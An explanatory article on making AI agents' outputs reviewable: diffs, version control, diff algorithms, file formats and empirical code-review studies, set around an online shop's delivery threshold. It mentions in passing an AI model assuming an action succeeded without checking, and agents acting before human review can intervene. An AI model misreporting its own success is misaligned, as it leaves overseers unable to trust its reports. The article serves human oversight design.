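# Choosing agent output formats that humans can diff, review and audit

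## What makes an agent's output easy to compare, review and audit?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a screen with a mouse. The lasting result of its work, such as a program, a report or a changed setting, is called an artifact. Some artifacts are plain text, and software can list which lines differ from the previous version. Others open only in the program that made them, or are part of a running system where people never see a file. Programmers have long checked each other's work by reading lists of changed lines. One argument for having agents work in text is that people could oversee them in the same way.

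### One setting, changed twice

Suppose an online shop running on Adobe Commerce offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and the owner asks an agent to lower the threshold to 40. According to Adobe's *Free shipping*, the agent would go to the administration screens, open Stores, Settings and Configuration, go to Sales and Delivery Methods, expand the free shipping section, enter the new figure under "Minimum Order Amount" and press "Save Config".

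A GUI agent, which looks at screenshots and acts by clicking and typing in a graphical interface, follows that same route. Its trace is the step-by-step record of its work. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for letting its Claude models operate a desktop, shows what a trace contains, such as a left click at [640, 60] (in pixels from the top left corner), a string of typed text, or a request for a new screenshot. For the delivery threshold, the trace would hold perhaps a dozen such entries, including the typed text "40".

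That entry does not name a field. Typed text goes wherever the last click put the cursor, so anyone who wants to know where the 40 went has to open the screenshots before and after it. If the agent clicked into the field without first selecting the old number, the field may now read 5040. Other mistakes are harder to spot. The same part of the screen has settings for whether tax counts towards the minimum and which countries get free delivery, and the "Save Config" button saves those too. A basket of 35 euros plus 7 euros of tax qualifies at the new threshold only if the tax setting is on. A stray click there could cost the shop money, and the owner would find it only by comparing two screenshots of the form and noticing that a "No" had become a "Yes". The agent's own report of success is weak evidence, since Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

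Now suppose the shop keeps its delivery settings in a text file. A CLI agent, which acts by issuing text commands, can open the file and change the number. Strictly, the model only produces text, and the software around it does the rest. This software is the harness: in the words of Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, it "calls the model, handles its tool calls, decides when to stop". Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one whose editing tool takes a file name, the exact old text and the new text, and rejects the edit if the agent has not read the file in the current session. After such an edit the owner can ask for a diff, a listing of the lines removed and added:

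```
--- a/config/shipping.yaml
+++ b/config/shipping.yaml
@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@
 free_delivery:
   enabled: true
   title: Free delivery
-  minimum_order_amount: 50
+  minimum_order_amount: 40
   include_tax: false
   countries: all
   sort_order: 1
```

### Reading the diff

This layout is what GNU, the free-software project behind a widely used diff program, calls the unified format. In the two-line header, three minus signs mark the older version of the file and three plus signs mark the newer one. The line with the @ signs shows that seven lines starting at line 12 of the old file correspond to seven lines starting at line 12 of the new one. The hunk follows, which is a contiguous block of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it. A line that begins with a minus sign is only in the old version, a line that begins with a plus sign is only in the new one, and a line that begins with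 a space is in both. The format has no sign for an edited line, so an edit appears as one line removed and another added, and the reader has to compare 50 with 40 by eye.

The unchanged lines around a change are its context, and the default is three on each side, according to GNU's *Unified Format*. They let the reader see that this minimum applies to free delivery and not to, say, a discount code. Deciding which lines to pair up is a separate, nontrivial problem for the software.

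A diff is useful in large part because it shows what did not change. The tax setting appears with a space in front, so it did not change. Every line outside the hunk is the same in both versions, so the owner can skip the rest of the file. The GUI agent's trace does not show whether anything else changed. But three lines of context can be too few. If a line near the top of the file sets all amounts in cents, the shop now gives free delivery on orders of 40 cents, and a person who reads only the hunk will approve the change.

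Diffs are most useful together with version control software, which records successive versions of a set of files so that people can return to any of them. The best-known example is Git. Each recorded version, called a commit, has an author, a date and a short message. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the shared version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual order: create a separate branch, commit the changes there, open the pull request, discuss it line by line, and merge it. The pull request page also shows the results of automatic tests next to the diff. In the shop, the agent would commit its one-line change on a branch, and the threshold would stay at 50 until the owner merged the change and the shop loaded the new file.

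All of this assumes a text-based format, one that a person can read and edit in a plain text editor. A binary format needs a particular program. The Git handbook shows that the standard comparison of two versions of a Word document produces only a line stating that the binary files differ. Some text files are also hard to compare. Xcode, Apple's programming environment, stores a project's build settings in a file that is technically text, but the handbook recommends treating it as binary because it is really a small database and its diffs "generally aren't helpful".

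### Comparable, reviewable, auditable

An artifact can easily be comparable, reviewable or auditable without being all three, though people who praise diffs often treat these as one property. An artifact is comparable if a tool can isolate what changed. It is reviewable if a person can judge the change before it takes effect. It is auditable if someone can establish afterwards what happened, who or what did it, and on whose instruction. The threshold change in a pull request has all three properties, or nearly, which is probably why they seem like one.

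When the GUI agent presses the button, the new threshold applies immediately, so nobody reviews the change first. According to Adobe's *Action Logs report*, Adobe Commerce can still record the time, the user's name, the IP address and the related changes if the shop has switched on logging for that type of action. The owner can then reconstruct the change the next morning, after a night of orders on the wrong terms. The change is therefore auditable but not reviewable, and if the agent logged in with the owner's account, the audit is incomplete because the log shows the owner's name.

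Output can be easy to compare without being easy to review or audit. During deployment, Adobe Commerce leaves a backup copy of its settings file next to the current one, and anyone can diff the two to see what changed. But the new file is already in force by then, so the diff comes too late for reviewing the change before it takes effect. Neither copy shows who made the change or why, which an audit would need.

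A person can review a change without a diff. A harness could pause before the click on "Save Config" and show the owner the filled-in form. The owner can judge the 40 and refuse it, even though no tool has identified the change and no record will remain if the harness discards the screenshot. The timing of the pause matters because Claude can send several clicks and keystrokes in one batch. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action runs.

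A comparison can also be too complete to be useful. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes one lookup formula that changes 500 cells. A tool can highlight all 500 correctly without helping the user understand the single decision behind them. The paper proposes a "semantic diff" that shows the formula and an explanation instead of the cells.

Even a very good diff can come too late to be useful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) follows an agent through a change to a code repository. Review at the pull request is early enough if merging is the step that matters, but too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or one of its commands has exposed a password. Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found traces clearly described in 37 of them, and the point at which a person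 or a policy could stop the agent clearly described in 6. A single coder rated the documents, and developers and researchers may have published less than their systems do. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who write about agents think much more about recording actions than about stopping them.

A diff compares files, but some of the shop's settings can live outside them. Adobe's *Store configuration management* lists six places where a setting can live, in order of priority. Environment variables, which are values that the hosting system passes to the program, override the shared settings file, and that file overrides the database that the administration screens write to. If an environment variable sets the threshold to 60, an edit to the file from 50 to 40 will show up cleanly in the diff but change nothing for customers.

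### How the agent acts and what it leaves behind

Adobe's page advises against editing the settings file by hand on a live shop. It recommends changing the setting in the administration screens of a development copy, running a command that writes the current settings to the file, and committing the file. An agent could change the setting entirely with clicks, and the owner would still get a diff to review before the live shop changed.

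Whether an agent works through the screen or through text commands doesn't determine whether its artifact is text or binary. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) provides examples of the less familiar combination, text commands that produce a binary artifact. It turns graphical programs such as the office suite LibreOffice and the 3D program Blender into command-line tools for agents. Every action is then a line of text, but the end product may still be a video.

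| | Leaves text | Leaves a binary file or a database entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts by text commands** | Edits the delivery threshold in a settings file | Renders a Blender scene to video |
| **Acts through the screen** | Draws a diagram in Draw.io, which saves it as XML, a text format | Types the new threshold into the live shop's administration screen |

Debates about terminals against screens tend to compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which mixes the effect of readable actions with the effect of readable output. In the top right cell, a reviewer can read the commands and follow what the agent asked for, but a line-by-line comparison of the two videos is useless. Yang and colleagues partly address this by having their tools keep a project file in a regular text format beside the final product, so that reviewers can at least compare the project. In the bottom left cell,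 the clicks are tedious to follow, but the reviewer can mostly ignore them and read the diff, as long as the agent did nothing else along the way.

### The case for text, and two doubts

Agents that leave their work as text may be easier for people to oversee. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) makes a strong version of this claim for agents that work in a terminal, the window where users type commands. In a terminal, one stream of text serves as conversation, explanation, chronological record and approval point, whereas a GUI agent's actions are visible but "not easily inspectable or reproducible". The paper bases its argument on the theory of interface design and the popularity of terminal tools among programmers. It also sketches an experiment to test the idea, in which the same people would oversee the same task through a text stream and through a replay of a screen. The experiment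 would measure how well their trust matches the agent's reliability, how accurately they intervene and how the task turns out. Its results would be much better evidence than popularity, which programmers' tastes alone could explain.

A diff doesn't help if people skim it, misread it or never open it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined the written instructions that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. These files are plain text with clean diffs, but no compiler or test will catch a mistake in them, so review is the only safeguard. Across 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 repositories, more than 70% of the changes to such files received no substantive review. The figure doesn't show how much reviewers would have caught. The layout of the text also matters. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review screen added on top of terminal agents, built partly because long plans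 are tedious to read as raw text. Its users can approve single hunks or attach an instruction to a particular line, instead of having to accept or reject the whole set of changes.

The other doubt is that some work has no text behind it that an agent can reach. Yang and colleagues, who want agents to use commands wherever possible, concede that screen control is still necessary when a program hides its internal state, has no commands for what the user wants done, cannot run without its window, or produces results that are visible only on screen. De Masi grants that spatial reasoning, visual design and multimedia need more than text. Current products already treat screen control as a last resort. In Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude first tries a dedicated connection to the service, then a shell command, then the browser. It takes over the screen only when none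 of those apply, for instance with hardware control panels or proprietary programs that have no other way in. How often agents succeed by each route needs to be measured. But a shop program with no settings file and no command for the delivery threshold would leave the agent only the administration screen.

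## How does software work out what changed?

Git stores each version of a file whole and doesn't record the keystrokes in between. When someone asks for a diff, the software has to infer the edit by comparing two versions. Glodny (2025) points out in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* that there is often more than one correct answer.

### The longest common subsequence

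Suppose the shop keeps a list of countries with free delivery, one per line, and someone edits it:

```
old version      new version
Austria          Austria
Belgium          France
France           Belgium
Germany          Germany
Italy            Spain
Spain            Sweden
```

A common subsequence is a series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, possibly with other lines in between. The software picks one and treats its lines as unchanged. It marks every other line in the old version as deleted and every other line in the new version as inserted. If the old version has N lines, the new version has M, and the common subsequence has L, the diff has N - L deletions and M - L insertions, or N + M - 2L changed lines. The longest common subsequence therefore gives the shortest diff.

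For the six countries, a person can find L by elimination. Italy is missing from the new version, so at most five old lines can survive. Belgium and France have swapped places, so only one of them can stay. That leaves four: Austria, Germany, Spain, and either Belgium or France. The shortest diff has 6 + 6 - 2 × 4 = 4 changed lines, and there are two such diffs:

```
 Austria          Austria
-Belgium         +France
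 France           Belgium
+Belgium         -France
 Germany          Germany
-Italy           -Italy
 Spain            Spain
+Sweden          +Sweden
```

Both diffs correctly turn the old list into the new one, but someone reading the left one will think Belgium moved down, while someone reading the right one will think France moved up. Nothing in the two files shows which country moved.

### Myers's route across a grid

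Six lines have only 64 subsequences, but each extra line doubles the number, so a program can't try them all on a real file. Most code review tools, including GitHub's, use Myers's algorithm instead, according to *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024). *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) introduced this algorithm, which turns the problem into a search for the shortest path across a grid.

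The old lines run along the top of the grid and the new lines run down the side. A step to the right deletes an old line, and a step down inserts a new one. Where the next old line and the next new line are equal, a diagonal step keeps the line. Every route from the top left corner to the bottom right is a valid diff, and a route with the fewest deletions and insertions is a shortest diff.

The algorithm first goes as far as it can for free. Then it works out the furthest points within reach of one paid step, then two, and so on, each time adding any free steps that follow. It has to remember only the furthest point on each diagonal of the grid, because a route that lags behind on the same diagonal at the same cost can never end up cheaper. It stops when it first reaches the far corner. Here are the points that matter for the country list, where (3, 2) means that the route has dealt with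 three old lines and two new ones:

| Paid steps | Furthest point | What happened since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | Kept Austria |
| 1 | (3, 2) or (2, 3) | Deleted Belgium and kept France, or inserted France and kept Belgium |
| 2 | (4, 4) | Completed the swap and kept Germany |
| 3 | (6, 5) | Deleted Italy and kept Spain |
| 4 | (6, 6) | Inserted Sweden |

The two diffs correspond to two routes that reach (4, 4) with the same number of edits. The diff tool's programmer chose how to break ties, and that choice determines which diff the shop owner sees.

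The method is fast when the versions are similar, as they usually are. Two files of 10,000 lines make a grid of about 100 million points. If the shortest diff has four changed lines, the search stays within nine diagonals, or at most 90,000 points. Git adds some shortcuts for very large changes, and these can miss the shortest diff, but this rarely matters. Glodny ran Git's algorithms on 163,974 pairs of file versions from Git's own history, and the Myers option gave a longer diff than necessary for about 1.5% of them, typically by 5%.

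### When the shortest diff misleads

A bigger problem is that the shortest diff can describe the edit poorly. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) gives an example from a messaging program. A developer moved a check for read-only messages from a longer function into its own function and left a call in its place. The Myers diff has 11 changed lines, and it shows the two lines that store the message text as removed from one place and added in another, although the developer hadn't touched them. Git's histogram algorithm produces a diff with 13 changed lines that shows the check moving out and the call taking its place. A reviewer would much prefer this longer diff.

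Such results occur because Myers's algorithm gives a blank line or a lone closing brace as much weight as the first line of a function. It can therefore match a brace in one function with a brace in another and treat it as unchanged. Bram Cohen's patience algorithm starts instead with lines that occur exactly once in each version. It keeps the longest series of these that appears in the same order in both, then repeats the process in the gaps, where more lines may be unique. If it finds no unique lines, it falls back on Myers's algorithm.

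Histogram also favours rare lines. It looks for a block of consecutive lines that both versions share, preferring blocks that are long or contain a rare line. It then marks that block as unchanged and repeats the search above and below it. Glodny reconstructed this algorithm from its nearly uncommented source code and found that it works quite differently from patience, although Git's manual describes it as an extension of patience.

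Nugroho and colleagues compared histogram with Myers on the histories of 14 Java projects. The two gave different counts of added or deleted lines in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, depending on the project. Two of the researchers then rated 377 file changes where the algorithms disagreed. For program code, they preferred histogram in 62.6% of cases and Myers in 16.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. For comments and other text that isn't code, they saw no difference in 71.6% of cases and split almost evenly on the others. The preference for histogram on code is large, though two researchers rating by their own criteria is weak evidence. The algorithms also marked different lines in at most 7.6% of the changed files in any project, so the choice will hardly ever matter for the shop's settings file.

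Histogram can also produce poor diffs. If someone moves a rare line from the top of a file to the bottom, the algorithm may match that line and mark everything else as changed. Glodny saw this in real commits, mainly where a block of code had moved. Git's final tidying step could also leave identical lines in a histogram diff marked as both removed and added. Chin (2025) described this fault in *xdiff*, a correction to Git's comparison code that the Git project adopted in March 2026. Myers is still the default for diffs. In *blame*, a change to one of Git's commands, Delpeuch mentions long-standing interest in switching to histogram, perhaps with Git 3.0.

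The tidying step makes diffs much easier to read. When someone adds a function below another one, the diff can often begin at either the new function's first line or the closing brace of the function above, and both are equally correct. Git now chooses between them by indentation and blank lines. Michael Haggerty, who wrote the rule, tuned it on about 6,000 diffs he had judged by hand. According to his analysis, Git's choice matched the human one in about 40% of diffs before the rule and over 97% after it.

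### Comparing syntax trees

In *Fine-grained, accurate and scalable source code differencing*, Falleri and Martinez list two further weaknesses, which no choice of algorithm fixes. Line comparison doesn't recognize moved or renamed code, and its hunks cut across the boundaries of statements and functions. If a programmer renames a variable, every line that mentions it appears as removed and added.

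GumTree, the best-known alternative, compares the structure of the code. *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (Falleri, Morandat and colleagues, 2014) describes its method. A parser, a program that applies the programming language's grammar, turns each version into a syntax tree. In this tree, the file contains classes, classes contain functions, and functions contain statements, down to single names and numbers. GumTree first pairs the largest identical branches. It then pairs the containers around them, such as two versions of a function, if more than half of their contents already match. It classes unpaired items as additions or deletions, paired items with a new name or value as updates, and paired items in a new place as moves.

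In the GumTree paper's example, a function returns "Foo!" when a number is 0. The new version returns "Bar" for 0 and "Foo!" for -1, and is private instead of public. A line diff shows two lines removed and three added. GumTree shows the statement that returns "Foo!" moving into a new branch, "public" changing to "private", and seven small additions for the new branch and return value. GumTree's output is more precise but no shorter, since it lists nine changes where the line diff has five lines.

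The evidence is mixed on whether people find this easier to read. Falleri and colleagues (2014) rated 144 small changes themselves, using three raters. A majority preferred GumTree for 66 changes and the line diff for 12, and found the two equally good for 61. In *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ten raters scored Git's line diff higher, at an average of 4.61 out of 6 compared with 4.09 for GumTree. These changes were more complex, and half of the raters were industry engineers with little experience of syntax trees, three of whom found GumTree's output hard to understand. The raters also saw GumTree in its own viewer and Git's diffs in a viewer that Lu and colleagues had built, so the display may explain some of the gap.

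BDiff, the researchers' own tool, scored highest, at 5.73. It compares lines but also recognises when someone has moved or copied a block. In one real commit, a developer moved a three-line block into one condition and copied it into another, which Git shows as 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones. In tests with artificial edits, though, BDiff missed about one in six block moves and copies, and some raters found its output chaotic when a change contained many of them.

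Tools that compare syntax trees also have trouble with moves in practice. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite an earlier comparison in which GumTree paired parts of the tree inaccurately in 20% to 29% of file revisions. GumTree compares one pair of files at a time, so code that moves to another file appears as a deletion in one file and an addition in the other. It also matches each item with at most one other, so if a programmer merges two copies of the same code into one function, GumTree can match only one copy and may pair the other with unrelated new code. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a tool that handles both situations, but it depends on detailed knowledge of Java.

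Tree comparison can hide changes that a reviewer needs to see. Lu and colleagues found that GumTree did not show split lines, joined lines or changes in a block's indentation. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, a paper about the notations in which models write edits, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) state that tree-based tools typically ignore changes to spaces and even to comments. Whether a tool ignores comments depends on the parser, since Lu and colleagues did see GumTree register a rewritten comment. Hiding spacing changes helps a reviewer of reformatted code. But a comment can make another tool skip a safety check, so a reviewer who relies only on the tree may miss an important change. Tree comparison is best used as a reading aid next to the line diff, which shows every change unless it is set to hide some.

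Asking a language model to list the changes is worse than using an ordinary program such as Git. Lu and colleagues tried two models, and the better one, GPT-5-mini, missed edits and gave wrong line numbers. It also took 38 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for Git. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to accept any when an ordinary program gives an exact answer.

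### Formats that keep diffs small

Because a line diff pairs only lines that are exactly equal, the layout of a file has a large effect on what the reader sees. Suppose the shop's delivery settings are in JSON, a common text format for data, with one setting per line:

```
{
  "enabled": true,
  "title": "Free delivery",
  "minimum_order_amount": 50,
  "include_tax": false,
  "countries": "all",
  "sort_order": 1
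}
```

If an agent changes only the 50, the diff has two changed lines. But suppose the agent writes a short script that loads the file, changes the number and saves everything again, and the script's JSON library sorts the keys alphabetically. The order of keys has no meaning in JSON, so the shop behaves exactly as it would after the smaller edit. The diff now looks like this:

```
 {
+  "countries": "all",
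   "enabled": true,
-  "title": "Free delivery",
-  "minimum_order_amount": 50,
   "include_tax": false,
-  "countries": "all",
-  "sort_order": 1
+  "minimum_order_amount": 40,
+  "sort_order": 1,
+  "title": "Free delivery"
 }
```

| Edit | Changed lines |
|---|---|
| New threshold, same order | 2 |
| Same threshold, keys sorted | 8 |
| New threshold, keys sorted | 8 |

Sorting the keys without touching the threshold also gives eight changed lines, so the size of the diff doesn't show whether a value changed. The owner has to match up the removed and added lines by eye. Two of the eight are there only because JSON puts a comma after every item except the last, and "sort_order" is no longer last. To avoid this, every program that saves the file should write the keys in the same fixed order. Sorting an existing file produces one large diff, which should go into its own commit.

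Putting one item on each line matters as much as the order. If a program minified the settings above, stripping all unnecessary spaces and line breaks, they would fit on a single line of about 120 characters. A new threshold would still give two changed lines, but the reader would have to find the one different digit in them. The minified code of a real website can run to many thousands of characters per line. Distinctive lines also help, because the software may match a repeated line with the wrong copy. In XML files, many elements share the same tags and a similar structure. BDiff needed on average 56% fewer edit actions than Git's line diff to describe changes to such files. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the repetition, which let BDiff describe more of the changes as moved or copied blocks.

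Items also need names that stay the same. If the shop numbers ten delivery rules by their position and someone inserts a new rule at the top, every rule gets a new number, and the diff has ten removed lines and eleven added ones. If each rule has a permanent name, the diff has only the one added line.

A file that records when it was last saved shows a change after every save, even if nothing else is different. Generated content has a similar effect on a larger scale. This is one reason notebooks, which store results next to code, are awkward to review. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models handle diffs, excludes generated code, copies of other people's code and spacing-only changes from its 1,000 edits. That is sensible for a test, but a reviewer can't always ignore such changes. A lock file, for instance, lists the exact version of every outside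 package that a program uses, including the packages that those packages need. One upgrade can change hundreds of its lines, and people are tempted to scroll past them, even though they list other people's code that the program is about to download. It is better to keep such files apart from handwritten ones and have a program regenerate them and check that the result is the same.

Reformatting is easier to prevent. If every contributor, human or agent, runs the same formatting program before each commit, spacing changes only when the content does. Git can also hide spacing changes, an option that Nugroho and colleagues used in their comparison, but this is risky in formats where spacing carries meaning. In the YAML settings file from the earlier example, the two spaces before the minimum order amount make it part of the free delivery settings. If an agent removes them, the amount no longer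 belongs to those settings, and a diff that ignores spacing doesn't show the change.

Some characters make a file's text look different on screen from what is stored. The Unicode Consortium's standard on source code handling therefore gives guidance for editors and review tools, and code-hosting sites such as GitHub show warnings on files that contain certain hidden characters.

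## How well do people find faults by reading changes?

A good diff shows every changed line, but the reader still has to notice when one is wrong. Almost all the research on this comes from code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change to a program and comments on it. In 1976 Michael Fagan described a formal version, where a group met to go through the code line by line. Most teams now review less formally, with one or two colleagues reading the diff when they have time, usually in a pull request or a similar tool.

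### What reviewers look for and what they find

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 employees, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorting 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers put it first. Only 14% of the comments were about defects. Twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as clearer names or the removal of unused lines. The comments about defects mostly pointed out small slips of logic, such as a case the author had forgotten. Six concerned high-level problems and five security.

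A clean change and a careless reading can both produce few comments, so these figures don't show how much the reviewers missed. Some interviewees complained about colleagues who comment on formatting because it is easy. Bacchelli and Bird think the main difficulty in finding faults is understanding the change. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. The owner of the online shop is well placed to check at least the delivery threshold, because they know what the number should be.

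Google's reviews are smaller and faster than most. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million changes that Google's programmers reviewed between 2014 and 2016. The median change modified 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Earlier research found medians of 44 lines at the chip maker AMD and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent. Most changes at Google had one reviewer, who approved them without any other comment.

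Sadowski and colleagues also asked developers about the review of one of their recent changes. Of the 44 who answered, 2 said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review at Google valuable. Google introduced review mainly to make people write code that others could understand, and it also spreads knowledge through a team, so it can be valuable without finding bugs. But its low rate of finding bugs matters to anyone who wants review mainly as a safety check.

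Researchers plant a known number of faults in a change and ask people to review it, so that they can count how many the reviewers miss.

### Splitting up a change

Suppose a pull request lowers the delivery threshold to 40 and also renames settings in six other files. Programmers call this a tangled change, and the usual advice is to split it. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested that advice on 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. The participants first programmed three small features in a simple arcade game to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. One part of the change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and half received them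 in two. The researchers had planted three faults, so each group of 14 could find at most 42 in total.

| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the p-value for false alarms is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A false alarm is a complaint about correct code. One participant, for example, wanted to fix a loop because it never used a certain variable, although that variable determined how often the loop ran. Screen recordings show that people with separate pull requests opened more of the surrounding files before they judged a change, which may explain the difference in false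 alarms. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well.

This is weak evidence for splitting changes. The one clear result rests on seven comments classified by a single researcher. The researchers also compared at least six outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If the six were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone would be about one in four. But 14 people per group are too few to rule out a useful effect on the number of faults found. An earlier experiment with students, cited by di Biase and colleagues, found that people completed review tasks better with separated changes and took about as long.

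Splitting a change doesn't seem to take reviewers any extra time, and it lets the owner accept one part and refuse another, such as accepting a new threshold but refusing a renaming.

### The last file in the list

GitHub and most similar tools list the changed files in alphabetical order. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a fault is harder to find near the end of the list. Their 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The researchers had planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, and the participants didn't know this.

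One fault concerned discounts. A comment in the code states that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 receive 10% off, but the code checks for something slightly different:

```
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

A customer at level 2 gets no discount. The other fault was in the shipping costs, which the program calculates by country. The section for the United Kingdom lacks the "break" statement that should end it, so the program continues into the section for all remaining countries and doubles the price. About half of the participants saw the discount fault in the first file and the shipping fault in the last, and the rest saw them in the reverse order.

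| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount fault | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping fault | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper reports that the odds of finding the discount fault were 64% lower in the last file than in the first. Odds are the number of people who found the fault divided by the number who didn't, so they were 34/22 (1.55) for the first file and 18/32 (0.56) for the last. The share of people who found it fell by less, from 61% to 36%. The difference for the shipping fault was small enough to be a coincidence.

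Fregnan and colleagues suspect that the two faults take different kinds of effort to find. An experienced programmer can spot a missing "break" without understanding the rest of the code, and one participant reported checking for it out of habit. To find the discount fault, a reviewer has to read the comment, work out what the code does and notice that they don't match. If this explanation is right, position matters most for faults that take some thought to find. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the two faults could differ in other ways.

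The participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, 73% denied that position had affected whether they found the discount fault. Reviewers probably can't correct for this effect by themselves, since they don't notice it.

Fregnan and colleagues also found this pattern in everyday work. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests, since test files attract fewer comments and often come late in the alphabet. Reviewers might also leave fewer comments on later files because they point out a recurring problem only where it first occurs, but one of the researchers checked 100 pull requests by hand and found this in only 8.

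It is much less clear whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that appear later. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Among files that a later pull request changed again, they counted a file as faulty if the message for that next change contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first place were faulty, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth place.

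The measure is crude because it labels more than half of these files faulty and counts repairs of bugs that existed long before the review. Position is also tied to pull request size, since only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file. The correlation between position and later fixes was about 0.02, which is close to zero.

For *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), the same three researchers surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical file order best, though 42.4% usually follow it. Some described commenting on one file and then finding a change further down that made the comment pointless. Others found it tiring to match code with its tests when the two were far apart in the list.

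The paper also reports that 63.9% of reviewers were concerned or unsure about missing bugs because of file order, but most of them answered "maybe". Among the 537 who follow alphabetical order, 42 said it had affected their ability to find bugs, 337 said "maybe" and 158 said no. Fregnan's participants judged this effect badly, so none of the three answers is strong evidence. Both papers by Rahman and his co-authors repeat the 64% from Fregnan's experiment as a change in the chance of finding bugs in general, when it is a change in the odds of finding one specific bug out of two.

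The experiment still supports a simple precaution. Whoever submits a change can say in the description which file matters most and ask the reviewer to start there. Fregnan and colleagues suggest this, and also that review tools could put the most critical files first. In the shop, "config/shipping.yaml" would happen to come early in an alphabetical list, but "theme/checkout.js" would come late even if it determined what customers pay.

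### The few-hundred-lines rule

Many guides advise reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice goes back to a study of a programming team at Cisco. Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software, published it in 2006 in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book by Jason Cohen and others. Over ten months, about 50 developers did about 2,500 reviews with Smart Bear's tool. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes, and the book concluded that reviewers become less effective beyond a few hundred lines.

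The study is weak evidence for any particular limit. Nobody planted faults, so the share that reviewers found is unknown. A large change may yield few defects per line because it contains few. Sadowski and colleagues note that changes of more than about 1,250 lines at Google often consist of generated code or large deletions, and attract fewer comments for that reason. Small changes also produce extreme defect rates. One defect in a ten-line change counts as 100 per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line change would need 100 defects to match it. On a chart, this effect alone can look like a steep drop in reviewers' attention as changes get larger. The data also come from one team, and the publisher had a product to sell.

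*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides better evidence for small changes. In the study, 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones with planted defects. Di Biase and colleagues report that reviewers did significantly better on the small change. But with only three changes, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the difficulty of the particular defects.

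Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind while working on a task. People with more of it were somewhat better at finding delocalized defects, which a reader can recognise only by connecting code in different places. The shop's mix-up between euros and cents was one such defect, which a short diff can hide. For other defects, working memory made hardly any difference. The experiment also compared ways of ordering the parts of a change, but the results were too uncertain to show whether order made a difference.

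In the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 9%, which fits the idea that people spread their attention more thinly over larger changes. But the share of files with later fixes did not rise steadily with size. It was above 60% for pull requests of two or three files, about 35% for those of ten, and above 59% for those of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. That may be right, but the low figure at ten files could also come from the kinds of project or change that happen to have ten files, and it relies on the same crude measure of faults, so it doesn't justify aiming for ten.

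Reviewers also miss a lot in changes that are well within the limit. The experiments by di Biase and by Fregnan both used changes of fewer than 300 lines. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had developers review whole programs instead of changes, with planted problems that ranged from wrong results to duplicated code and misleading comments. The table shows how people did without help from AI:

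| What people reviewed | Planted problems found |
|---|---|
| Arcade game: about 100 lines of changes, three faults | 37 of 84 (44%) |
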